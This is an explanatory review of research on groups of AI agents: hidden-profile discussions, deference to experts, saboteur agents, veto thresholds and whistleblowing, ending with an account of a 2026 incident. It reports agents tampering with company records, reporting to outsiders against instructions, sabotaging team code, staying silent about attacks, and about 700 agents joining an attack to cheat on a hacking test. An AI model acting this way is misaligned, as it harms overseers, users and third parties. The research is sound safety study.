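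None of these facts rules out a destination by itself. The bridge is still open when the river is just below it, and a release of water matters only if the river is already high. A truck heading for a tunnel is ordinary traffic, and the fire could be anywhere. An agent that adds its own fact to the seven shared ones still sees two well-equipped destinations and one poor one. The agents have to combine their facts to learn that the bridge is about to flood and that fire has cut off the tunnel, so the driveway to North Hill is the only route left. A group that combines only the two facts about the river will probably choose East Town, which is also wrong.

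No method of choosing among the members' first answers, including voting, can solve this problem, because no member starts with the right answer. Discussion could therefore add much more here than on an ordinary quiz question.

### What people do with scattered facts

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had groups of four students choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones, while the others had four of each. When every member read everything, 83 percent of 18 groups chose A. In another 38 groups, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones. Together the four members still had every fact, and the instructions warned them that their information might differ. Only 18 percent of these groups chose A.

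Discussion didn't correct the members' first impressions. In the groups whose information favoured candidate B, 61 percent of members preferred B beforehand and 75 percent afterwards. After the discussion, members also remembered more good points about the winner, most of which everyone had read beforehand.

Stasser and Titus explain this with two biases. People mostly mention facts that support their own preference, and a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up. Suppose each member who knows a fact has a 30 percent chance of mentioning it. A fact that all four know then comes up 76 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), while a private fact comes up 30 percent of the time. Solving the evacuation problem requires four private facts. Even if each had an 80 percent chance of coming up, all four would come up only 41 percent of the time.

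Seven groups found A despite the scattered facts, and all seven started with at least two members who favoured A.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of this kind in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups mentioned more of the facts everyone had than of the private ones, by about two standard deviations, a very large difference. Groups with scattered facts were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts. Paying people doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes rated every characteristic, so that subjects had less reason to disagree about its value, and paid subjects for choosing the best candidate. Groups still found that candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

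Disagreement before the discussion seems to help. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. They formed the groups based on which candidate each student preferred beforehand.

| Group before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 | 100% |
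| Scattered facts, all preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Scattered facts, members disagreed and nobody was right | 46 | 26% |
| Scattered facts, members disagreed and one was right | 42 | 62% |

Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71 percent of the facts, while groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54 percent. The members of one such group told each other whom they preferred, saw that they agreed, and finished without mentioning any facts.

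The benefit of disagreement among people who are all wrong is barely statistically significant, and Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit. The benefit of having one right member is much clearer. In those 42 groups, a vote before the discussion would have given the best candidate at most a three-way tie, so discussion led many groups to a right answer that a majority vote would not have chosen. The effect is still weaker than the "truth wins" pattern, in which one right member is nearly always enough. The researchers also couldn't control who would prefer the best candidate, and those people may have been unusually good at weighing evidence.

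### Groups of models leave facts unsaid

Groups of AI models have the same difficulty. Li and colleagues designed three of their tasks by hand, adapted five from human studies, and had GPT-4.1 write the other 57. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents were usually right with all the facts and usually wrong with only their own share of them. Across 15 models, single agents with all the facts were right 80.7 percent of the time, but only 30.1 percent of group members were right after discussion. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents did best, at 67.1 percent. Models that reasoned better alone didn't reliably do better in groups.

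On the three hand-made tasks, Li and colleagues also tested people, in 24 groups of four.

| | Own facts only | After discussion | All the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 used complete information better than people did but gained less from discussion. Discussion closed a little over half of the performance gap between partial and complete information for people, and a little under a third for GPT-4.1. The comparison is rough because there were so few groups and tasks.

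The set-up also made sharing unnecessarily hard. Nobody told the agents that their facts differed, and the prompt limited each message to one or two sentences. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents about the difference, their score on the three tasks rose from 23.3 to 36.7 percent. Agents instructed to share everything still scored only 46.7 percent, so they left out important facts or failed to use them.

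To find out which, the researchers attached all of each agent's facts to its first message. GPT-4.1 then scored 92.6 percent on a set of 18 tasks. The agents could evidently use the facts once they had them, so most of the loss came from facts that nobody mentioned.

On the same 18 tasks, Li and colleagues tried a procedure that doesn't tell agents that their information differs. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting.

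| Model | Ordinary discussion | Structured sharing | All facts attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 80.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3% | 72.7% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.3% | 74.3% | – |

These gains probably overstate how much the procedure would help on a typical task. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0 percent after ordinary discussion across the full benchmark, so either the 18 tasks were unusually hard for it or the comparison differed in some other way.

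Telling an agent to argue with the others helped less reliably. On the three hand-made tasks, one adversarial agent in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3 to 49.2 percent, but it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6 percent. Gemini's groups had been sharing their facts well, and the adversarial agent apparently disrupted this.

In *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a program directs the discussion. After each message, every agent states how likely it thinks each answer is. The program uses these figures and estimates of how much the last message repeated or added to choose the next request. The request can be for a challenge to the leading answer, an explanation of a disagreement, or a fact nobody has mentioned. The program sends requests for facts to the agent that has spoken least.

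Twelve models averaged 26 percent on HiddenBench when their agents took turns speaking, and 83 percent with the best version of the program, which follows fixed rules. Agents that had all the facts and voted without discussion scored lower, at about 70 percent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from 2026, went from 43 to 100 percent, so recent models can still fail badly at this without help.

Much of the gain may come simply from asking agents for facts that nobody has mentioned. An agent that gets such a request can infer that it may know something the others don't, and the agents that took turns had no such hint. Accuracy stayed high when the program picked at random among the requests it judged acceptable. It fell most when Babu and colleagues removed the request aimed at quiet agents. The full program also uses a lot of computation, because it tries out every possible request at each step and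 discards all but one.

Neither study tests whether these methods make decisions worse when the group's first impression is right. In every HiddenBench task, the shared facts point to a wrong option, so a procedure that turned groups against their early favourite would score well even if it led them to decide badly in ordinary cases. Such a test is most important for the structured procedure, which makes every agent argue against the leading option.

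One newer model did well without a special procedure. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) covers 400 discussions per model, in which four agents chose between two options when hiring, investing, buying property or making similar decisions. Most members voted for the right option in about 85 percent of discussions among Mythos 5 agents, but in only 17 to 36 percent among other Claude models, even though single agents with all the facts were nearly always right.

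After discussion, groups of the weaker models did worse than a coin toss, which would be right half the time. The scores aren't directly comparable with those on HiddenBench, whose generated tasks have at least three options and are meant to require every private fact. But the gap between Mythos 5 and the other Claude models is far too large to be due to chance, so groups of models don't have to fail at hidden profiles.

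### Teams that know who the expert is

In a hidden profile, nobody knows in advance who has the important facts, so a team might do better if it knew which member to follow. Pappu, El and colleagues tested this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), using teams of four that discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted.

Two of the tasks Pappu and colleagues used come from management training. The team ranks 15 items by their usefulness for survival after a crash landing on the moon or a fire on a yacht. The score is the total distance from an official ranking by NASA or the US Coast Guard, so lower is better. A third task, based on the student president problem, asks for a ranking of four candidates. In the main version of each task, one agent had all the expert information. When the researchers identified this agent to the team, they told the team to adopt its complete ranking,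 change a position only for a clear reason, and avoid averaging.

| Ranking error | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 14.8 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Yacht | 20.0 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.5 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Four experts together did about as well as one, so discussion wasn't the problem. A team of one expert and three agents without the information did much worse, and on the survival tasks it hardly mattered whether the three knew who the expert was. The gap between the team and its expert also grew as team size increased from two to eight. According to Pappu and colleagues, human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

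The transcripts suggest that the agents compromised. In one discussion about the moon, the expert explained that a portable heater was of little use because the team would be on the sunlit side and spacesuits regulate temperature. Another agent acknowledged these points but proposed ranking the heater eighth as a compromise. On the moon and student president tasks, teams that made more such proposals fell further behind their expert, and teams that deferred more often came closer. The pattern on the yacht task was similar but not statistically significant. These correlations don't prove that compromise caused the errors. The models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, were also small and old.

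Pappu and colleagues then tested stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. Teams that had not learned who the expert was fell 6.3 to 41.1 percent short of a perfect chooser. In their summary, the researchers present these figures as how far teams fell short of their best member even when told who it was, which their results don't support. The table gives accuracy in percent. MATH-500 is a set of competition mathematics problems.

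| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| *Humanity's Last Exam* | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79.0 |

The 41.1 percent is the shortfall from 47.5 to 28 on *Humanity's Last Exam*. Teams that knew the expert fell about 4 to 24 percent short of the perfect chooser, and they beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. The researchers had used the answer key to identify the expert on each question, which is help no real team would have. Without it, teams did about as well as their best model on four benchmarks and ten points worse on MATH-500.

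Compromise is also a less convincing explanation here, because answers B and C have no midpoint for a team to settle on, as third and thirteenth place do in a ranking. The evidence that teams dilute a known expert's knowledge is therefore strong for small models on ranking tasks and much weaker for capable models on single-answer questions.

### A saboteur in the team

An agent that shifts a team's answer only a little can do only limited good or harm. Pappu and colleagues tested the harmful case with the same small models and two survival tasks. They gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to make the team's result worse. No agent had expert information, so the others had to rely on their prior knowledge of survival on the moon or at sea.

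With a saboteur present, the teams' errors rose very little across different team sizes, and for teams of Claude agents, teams of GPT agents and mixed teams. Pappu and colleagues suggest that settling near the middle of members' views, which diluted the expert's ranking, also diluted the saboteur's. If three members roughly agree and a fourth presents an absurd list, the team's compromise will stay fairly close to the three. A team that followed its most persistent member would be in more danger. If they are right, training agents to yield to a confident specialist could remove a protection against sabotage.

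The experiment gives better evidence that the teams resisted the saboteur than of why they did. Pappu and colleagues didn't measure how often agents compromised with the saboteur, so the others may have recognised its ranking as bad and ignored it. The worst possible ranking is easy to recognise, because it puts oxygen near the bottom. A saboteur that moved only two or three important items might do more damage. In Hao and colleagues' debate experiments, a single peer with plausible wrong reasoning often misled a model that had been right. Pappu and colleagues also ran each condition only three times.

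### One level of trust for everyone

A small calculation shows why a fixed habit of compromise can't suit both an expert and a saboteur. Suppose a lone member places an item d positions away from where the other three place it, and the team moves a fraction w of the way towards the lone member. The team's error is (1 − w)d if the lone member is right and wd if the others are. When the lone member is right with probability q, the average error is

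q(1 − w)d + (1 − q)wd

If the two sides are eight places apart and all four members have equal weight (w = 1/4), the team ends up six places off with a lone expert and two places off with a saboteur. Raising w to 3/4 swaps the two errors. If experts and saboteurs are equally common, the average error is four places whatever the weight. The team can reduce this average only by giving experts more weight than saboteurs, which requires some way to tell them apart.

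Instructions to defer run into this problem. For the moon task, Pappu and colleagues used an automatic optimiser to find a better way to tell the team about its expert. The resulting prompt described copying the expert's ranking exactly as the safest strategy, and it cut the team's error from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. The same prompt would presumably make a team copy a saboteur labelled as the expert. Pappu and colleagues didn't test that, but in Qu and colleagues' experiments, titles such as "research director" made models adopt right and wrong answers at similar rates.

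Anthropic makes a similar argument by pairing its hidden-profile test with a second test, in which an agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it can't observe. The agent relies on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that affect the decision, and the agent isn't warned that any source may be unreliable. The scouts' reports partly overlap, so a false report will eventually contradict an honest one.

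An agent that trusts everyone does badly in the lying-scout test, while one that sticks with the consensus does badly in the hidden-profile test. Anthropic therefore argues that "turning a simple dial" towards trust or scepticism fixes one failure and worsens the other. Human institutions make trust conditional instead. Courts, for example, discount testimony from people with something to gain but protect a lone witness, and people who lie risk their reputations. Agents mostly lack such institutions, and Anthropic concludes that developers will have to build them.

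Mythos 5's results weaken the case that only new institutions can solve the problem. In the lying-scout test, Mythos 5 chose the right route about 85 percent of the time even when the bad scout lied often, while Sonnet models fell to about 62 percent. It also scored about 85 percent on hidden profiles. If models differed only in how trusting they were, a model that did well on one test should do badly on the other. Mythos 5 did well on both with no courts or reputations to rely on, so a more capable model can make its trust conditional to some extent by itself.

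The claim about the dial concerns changes that make a model more or less trusting of everyone. Mythos 5 evidently does something more selective, so it doesn't refute that claim. Hussain and Nielbo found the same trade-off in their tests of conformity, where most prompts that helped models keep right answers also stopped them from accepting corrections. A more capable model may make fewer errors of both kinds, but a blanket instruction to be more sceptical could still make it reject good evidence.

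A model could also pass both tests by believing every new fact unless other sources contradict it, but this rule would fail elsewhere. It catches the lying scout because other scouts report on the same things. It also works in a hidden profile, where nobody contradicts the private facts and all of them are true. But suppose one agent in the evacuation problem falsely announces that a landslide has just covered the driveway to North Hill. No other agent has recent information about the driveway, so the lie looks just like an honest private fact. A model following the rule would believe it and rule out the only safe destination.

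Neither Anthropic nor Pappu and colleagues tested a team with both an honest expert and a liar whose claims nobody else could check. On such a team, judging the messages alone more accurately may not be enough. An agent could ask for the sensor reading or document behind a claim, which an honest member could usually supply and a liar would have to forge.

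## Alarms and reports: letting one member's objection count

When a group checks whether code is safe to release or a payment is fraudulent, approving a bad case may do far more harm than stopping a good one. A majority vote may then be the wrong rule, because the other members can outvote the only one who has noticed a danger. If one or two objections are enough to raise an alarm, the group catches more dangers but also raises more false alarms.

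### Five reviewers and three thresholds

Suppose five reviewers check each case independently. Each flags 60 percent of dangerous cases and, by mistake, 2 percent of safe ones. If one flag is enough to stop a case, a danger gets through only when all five miss it:

dangers caught = 1 − 0.4⁵ = 99.0 percent

safe cases stopped = 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6 percent

A majority rule needs three flags to stop a case. It catches only 68.3 percent of dangerous cases but stops fewer than one safe case in 10,000. The table also shows the results of each threshold for 10,000 cases, of which 10 are dangerous.

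| Flags needed | Dangers caught | Safe cases stopped | Dangers caught, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 9,990 safe cases | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 9.6% | 9.9 | 960 | 1% |
| 2 | 91.3% | 0.38% | 9.1 | 38 | 19% |
| 3 | 68.3% | 0.008% | 6.8 | 0.8 | 90% |

With a threshold of one, about 99 of every 100 alarms are false because safe cases far outnumber dangerous ones. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because a rule that never stopped anything would be right in 99.9 percent of these cases.

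The best threshold depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. Lowering the threshold from three flags to two catches 2.3 more dangers and adds about 38 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a missed danger is more than about 16 times as bad as a false alarm. Lowering it from two to one catches 0.8 more dangers and adds about 920 false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a missed danger is more than 1,200 times as bad as a false alarm, or 11 times as bad if one case in ten is dangerous.

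A single flag is weak evidence of danger when four other reviewers have looked at the same material and not flagged it. Exactly one of the five reviewers raises a flag in 7.7 percent of dangerous cases and 9.2 percent of safe ones, so a case with one flag is slightly less likely to be dangerous than a case nobody has reviewed. Exactly two raise a flag in 23 percent of dangerous cases but only 0.38 percent of safe ones, so two flags multiply the odds of danger by about 61.

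This changes if only one reviewer has seen the evidence, as in a hidden profile. The others' silence then gives no evidence either way, and the single flag multiplies the odds of danger by 30 (60 percent divided by 2 percent). A sensible threshold therefore depends on how many members could have noticed the problem, as well as how many objected.

Correlated errors greatly reduce the benefit of a low threshold. Suppose 30 percent of dangers are of a type that no reviewer can recognise, and each reviewer independently catches six out of seven of the rest. Each reviewer still catches 60 percent overall. But a single-flag rule catches 70.0 percent of dangers and a majority catches 68.4 percent, so the advantage of the lower threshold falls from 31 percentage points to less than two. If false flags remain independent, the lower threshold still stops 9.6 percent of safe cases.

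### A veto for four judges out of fourteen

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested a low threshold on real models. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts checked the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5 percent of it invalid.

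The judges tended to approve feedback whether or not it was valid. Most accepted more than 96 percent of valid feedback but caught less than 25 percent of invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5 percent, but it also rejected about 16 percent of the valid feedback.

A majority vote of the 14 models caught 19.2 percent of invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues' *minority veto*, which rejects an item when at least four models object, caught 30.9 percent and still accepted 95.5 percent of valid feedback.

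The researchers mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The majority's estimate was off by up to 4.8 percentage points, and the veto's by up to 2.8. These figures make the veto look better at finding bad feedback than it was. In 1,000 pieces of feedback, about 75 would be invalid. At the measured rates, the veto would reject 23 of those and 42 valid ones. It would accept 935 pieces when 925 are valid, but the totals are close only because the 52 invalid pieces it accepts are mostly offset by the 42 valid ones it rejects.

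No threshold could have caught all the invalid feedback, because 26 percent of it got past all 14 judges (one of the paper's captions gives 29 percent). Fourteen independent judges who each caught 20 percent would together miss only about 4 percent. Much of the invalid feedback evidently fell into a shared blind spot, like the one in the invented example.

How each rule treated missing answers also mattered. About 9.7 percent of the judgements were unusable, mostly because a judge's output didn't match the required format. The majority rule counted an item as invalid unless enough judges approved it, so a missing answer had the same effect as an objection. Before the researchers repaired most of the missing answers, the majority rule's largest error was 14.8 points. The veto counted only actual objections, so missing answers hardly affected it.

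Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they needed human labels to identify four as the best threshold, and that they tested only one kind of task. A developer with other judges or other material would have to find the threshold again. The researchers got better estimates, with a largest error of 1.2 points, by using human labels to measure and correct each judge's bias. However, that method only estimates how much of a model's output is bad and doesn't identify which items to stop.

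### Agents that report without being asked

Unlike a judge on a panel, who only has to answer a question, an agent doing other work has to notice a problem and raise it unprompted. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), researchers staged misconduct in simulated workplaces and recorded whether agents disclosed it to someone outside the conversation without the user's instruction or knowledge. Rates varied widely between model families. Agents reported less often when their assigned task was more complex, and also when they had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow. They reported substantially more often when the system prompt nudged them to act morally.

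According to *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the study combined emails to government officials, media contacts and authorities inside the organisation in one count. A note to the compliance office is much less drastic than a leak to a newspaper, so a high overall rate could be reassuring or alarming.

Anthropic obtained similar results with Petri, a tool in which one model stages scenarios for another and judge models score the outcome. The tested models had routine tasks, such as summarising documents, and evidence of wrongdoing was buried in the files. On a scale from 0 to 1, whistleblowing scores ranged from about 0.25 for GPT-5 to about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.1. Scores fell sharply when the instructions gave the model less freedom to act, and GPT-5's dropped below 0.05. They also fell when the organisation's leaders were not complicit.

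Some models also tried to report "wrongdoing" that was harmless in the scenario, such as a company releasing clean water into the sea or adding sugar to sweets. Anthropic suggests that these models were following a familiar story rather than consistently trying to prevent harm. If so, a high reporting rate in a staged scandal is weak evidence of how well a model can tell a real problem from an apparent one.

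Newer models can fail either by helping to conceal wrongdoing or by reporting it against instructions. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), agents run the laptop of Marcus, an invented founder who is closing his company and has paid himself $35,000. Marcus asks the agent to send investors a notice with a total that leaves out this money. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the notices and later removed the payment from the company's records. In another, it sent the notices, found stronger evidence of fraud and told the company's lawyer. It then warned the investors not to rely on the notice, although Marcus had told it to stop.

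GPT-5.5 tampered with the records in 13 of 20 runs, DeepSeek V4 in all 20 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Lynch and colleagues were searching for striking failures, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. They argue that the agent should have refused to help further, because it might have been mistaken about Marcus and couldn't have taken back a warning to outsiders.

These tests set one agent against its user or employer. They don't show what an agent does when most of the other agents in its group want to go ahead.

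### One agent against its group

Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) come closer to that situation in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*. In a software task, a scripted teammate asks the model to approve switching off a required test. In a hospital task, a patient's oxygen is falling after three failed attempts to insert a breathing tube, and a teammate wants a fourth, which the emergency protocol forbids. The researchers varied how many teammates backed the request, and the table shows how often the model approved it.

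| Model and task | 1 teammate | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, software | 22% | 43% | 48% | 43% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, software | 0% | 6% | 3% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, software | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3, hospital | 19% | 28% | 28% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, hospital | 6% | 42% | 33% | 22% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hospital | 0% | 6% | 6% | 8% |
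| Claude Opus 5.5, hospital | 0% | 3% | 3% | 6% |

The upward trend is statistically clear for Opus in the software task and for GLM in the hospital. Several of the other changes amount to two or three runs out of 36. Opus approved in only 8 percent of runs when its 15 other teammates were neutral, so their support, rather than their mere presence, raised its approval rate. A few opponents affected Opus about as much as many did, as in Asch's experiments.

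In these tasks the model already has a veto, because the unsafe step needs its approval. A low alarm threshold doesn't help if the one member that objects then gives in. But three of the five leading models in the software task never gave in, so a developer can reduce this risk by choosing the model carefully.

A lone reviewer can also fail to object because it hasn't read all the evidence. Wu, Pappu and colleagues had a model review the work of up to 16 teammates, each with a test log. One teammate had deleted log entries that revealed a forbidden edit. With 16 teammates, Fable made claims about every log, left some unopened and didn't report the deletion in 31 of 36 runs, and Opus did the same in 22 of 36. Neither model did this with one or four teammates. Astra and Sol opened all 16 logs every time.

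Whether the reviewer reported the deletion depended on the number of logs, not the number of teammates. Across the five leading models, the reviewer reported the deletion in all 186 runs in which it opened the altered log, and in none of the 138 in which it didn't. The calculation with five reviewers assumes that each one examines every case. A reviewer that opens four of 16 logs without regard to their contents has at most a one-in-four chance of catching a single altered log. Making reviewers more willing to object wouldn't help with this, so the remedy is to record which logs each one has opened.

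Every run in these two experiments contained something to object to, so the results don't show how often the same models would raise false alarms.

An agent can also refuse to take part without warning anyone. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), Zarov, Course and colleagues trained a model with 120 billion parameters to work in organisations of up to nine agents that all earn the same reward. They tested saved versions of the model from different stages of training, running each scenario 30 times per version. In one scenario, based on the Hugging Face incident, other agents press the model to join a cyberattack. No agent is known to have warned a human in that incident.

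| Scenario | Refused to take part | Reported to humans, early in training | Reported to humans, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other agents urge it to join a cyberattack | All runs | 77% of runs | 0% of runs |
| It could take control from a human committee | All runs | 100% of runs | 7% of runs or fewer |
| Engineers must sign a doctored safety report | At least 99% of engineers | 68% of engineers | 53% of engineers |

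Reports about the doctored document fell from 68 percent to 36 percent midway through training, then recovered to 53 percent, and the overall decline could be chance. The other two declines were large and lasting. The agents usually still recognised the problem. At least one agent considered alerting the humans in 97 to 100 percent of the cyberattack runs until late in training, and in 70 percent at the end.

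Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they didn't test this. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (2026) describes how shared rewards could actively discourage it. If a team is rewarded for completing tasks and nobody checks whether they are safe, then when a report stops an unsafe task, every member loses its reward, including the reporter. Once agents do report, more witnesses give the group more chances to stop an unsafe task. But when all the agents run the same trained model, more witnesses also make it harder for training to teach a silent group to report.

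Other models behave differently from Avalon-M1, which is not a frontier model. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents worked in teams with a peer that cheated. Claude Opus mentioned the cheating in 97 percent of its final reports when told to expect an auditor and in 90 percent otherwise. Claude Sonnet did so in 87 percent either way, and the other models in 0 to 20 percent. Expecting an auditor made little difference overall: the rate across all the models was 31 percent for agents told to expect one and 29 percent for the rest. *The Troy Moment* (2026) cites a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which some agents in large research swarms began to report others without being told to. Models in groups therefore sometimes report their peers, but a developer can't assume that any particular model will.

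### Who should receive the report

An agent can flag a problem to a responsible human, such as its user, a manager or a compliance office, and leave the decision to them. It can also report to outsiders, such as a regulator, the police or a journalist. Nobody can take back information once it has left the organisation, and a false accusation can do serious damage. A threshold of one objection may therefore be reasonable for an internal flag but reckless for an outside report. In the example with 10,000 cases, the 960 false alarms would be a nuisance if they went to an internal reviewer, but intolerable if they went to the police.

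Developers' rules generally favour raising concerns internally. Lynch and colleagues quote OpenAI's model specification, which rules out "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality". Under Anthropic's equivalent document, Claude should raise concerns or decline the task. Anthropic considers autonomous whistleblowing inappropriate for current systems because they often see only part of a situation and misunderstand what they see.

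Reporting a concern internally achieves little if the person who receives the report is the wrongdoer. The essay *AIs as Whistleblowers* therefore argues that AI companies should give the agents they use internally a reporting channel and train them to use it. In one of its examples, an agent that is speeding up a training program discovers that its own user arranged for an outside account to have access to unreleased models, so telling the user would only warn the culprit. As agents take over more research, they will also see files and messages that no employee reads, and they don't risk their careers by reporting, as human whistleblowers do.

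The essay's proposed rules would require an agent to investigate before it reports. If someone has deleted three safety tests with the note "remove flaky tests", the agent should check who approved the change and whether better tests replaced the old ones. Investigating first would reduce false alarms, but it would use time and computing power that the user wanted for something else.

The essay also lists objections to its own proposal. Poorly judged reports could make genuine ones harder to notice. Dishonest employees could plant evidence against a colleague. An agent that investigates its user may need a private workspace and hidden reasoning, which a misaligned model could also use to scheme. Companies have little reason to install a system that might report them, and their ordinary monitoring may catch the same misconduct. A reporting channel outside the company might still be necessary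 when the misconduct involves the company's leaders, though it could expose confidential information.

Privacy is a stronger objection in people's homes. Slavkovik and colleagues discuss a smart house that detects marijuana in a teenager's room and calls the police. They think the home deserves very strong protection, and their scheme covers only reports about the company that made the agent. The scheme has three levels: internal compliance, an independent auditor and a regulator. An agent starts at the lowest level and goes higher only if the matter is urgent or the lower level fails to act. The system checks that the agent had legitimate access to the information and that reliable evidence doesn't contradict the claim before the report is treated as protected whistleblowing. It then replaces the agent's identity with a pseudonym.

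Slavkovik and colleagues say little about agents that report other agents, a case they call perhaps the hardest to argue for. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) propose *whistleblower agents* that earn a reward for detecting collusion, such as agents secretly fixing prices. Some would do ordinary work and collect a bounty when an overseer confirms a report, while others would only monitor other agents. Idowu and colleagues argue that the reports needn't be perfectly accurate, because even a moderate risk of exposure could deter collusion.

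The bounty would determine how readily these agents raise an alarm. Suppose an agent earns B for a confirmed report and loses C for a false one. If it thinks a report has probability p of being right, reporting pays when

p > C / (B + C)

With a bounty of 10 and a penalty of 1, the agent gains by reporting anything it considers more than 9 percent likely. With no penalty, it gains by reporting everything. Idowu and colleagues don't test the proposal, but they recognise that agents might file false reports against competitors or take turns colluding and confessing to collect rewards. Checking reports could also take a lot of work, since an agent's account of its suspicions may be hard to verify.

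Some experimental evidence suggests that reports can contain harm, but it comes from human observers. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation* (Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, 2026), people instructed either a human or an AI to report dice rolls, and dishonest reports took money from a charity. Delegating to AI did more harm than delegating to a human. But when 300 observers could pay to flag an instruction, they flagged the worse ones more often, which fully offset the extra harm from using AI. However, observers could see the instruction itself, and a flag immediately cancelled the instructor's gain in the charity's favour, whereas most real reports need someone to investigate and act.

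Giving every member a veto also gives one to any compromised member. A low threshold protects well against a compromised member that never objects, but poorly against one that always does. If one of the five reviewers in the earlier example is a saboteur that never flags anything, a single-flag rule still catches 97 percent of dangers, while a majority rule's catch rate falls from 68 percent to 48 percent. If the saboteur flags everything, the single-flag rule stops every case. In that case, requiring two flags would stop 7.8 percent of safe cases, and requiring a majority would stop only 0.2 percent.

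*How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?* describes a small experiment in which both problems appeared. Six copies of one OpenAI model carried out a scientific study, and in six of the 11 runs one of them had secret instructions that presented distortions of the data as scientific standards. In one run, the auditor noticed the distortion and the coordinator demanded a correction six times. The saboteur refused, and the team handed in the study without that part. The author describes this as a veto over a third of the work. In another run, the saboteur was the auditor, and it used its access to rewrite the other agents' code until the final data were corrupt. An auditor needs permission to read the code and stop the study, but not to edit the code.

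## A real case: the agents that did not warn anyone

Some AI agents report wrongdoing without being asked in staged tests, but investigators found none that warned a human during a real attack in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and intended each to work alone. Some found a message board that other agents had improvised. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were trying to learn how the test would be scored so that they could cheat on it.

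The main evidence comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. This was far too much to read, so they had copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol search it. Some of the attacking agents ran on the same model, and it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so the counts are approximate.

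### Doubts, refusals and warnings

A website about the case, *The Hugging Face Incident*, gives figures for doubts and warnings that partly differ from the investigators' own.

| Agents that | Wijk and colleagues | *The Hugging Face Incident* |
|---|---|---|
| Were involved | About 1,200 | 1,206 |
| Joined the attack | About 700 | About 700 |
| Questioned taking part | No count | At least 20 |
| Considered warning a human | 3 to 6 | 3 |
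| Tried to warn a human | None found | None found |

The website's figure of 20 is the number of transcripts in which an agent asked itself whether to take part in the attack or in other cheating or hacking, so some of these doubts may not have been about Hugging Face. Its figure of three is the number of its quotations from agents that considered giving a warning. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found ten possible cases of this, of which three to six were genuine.

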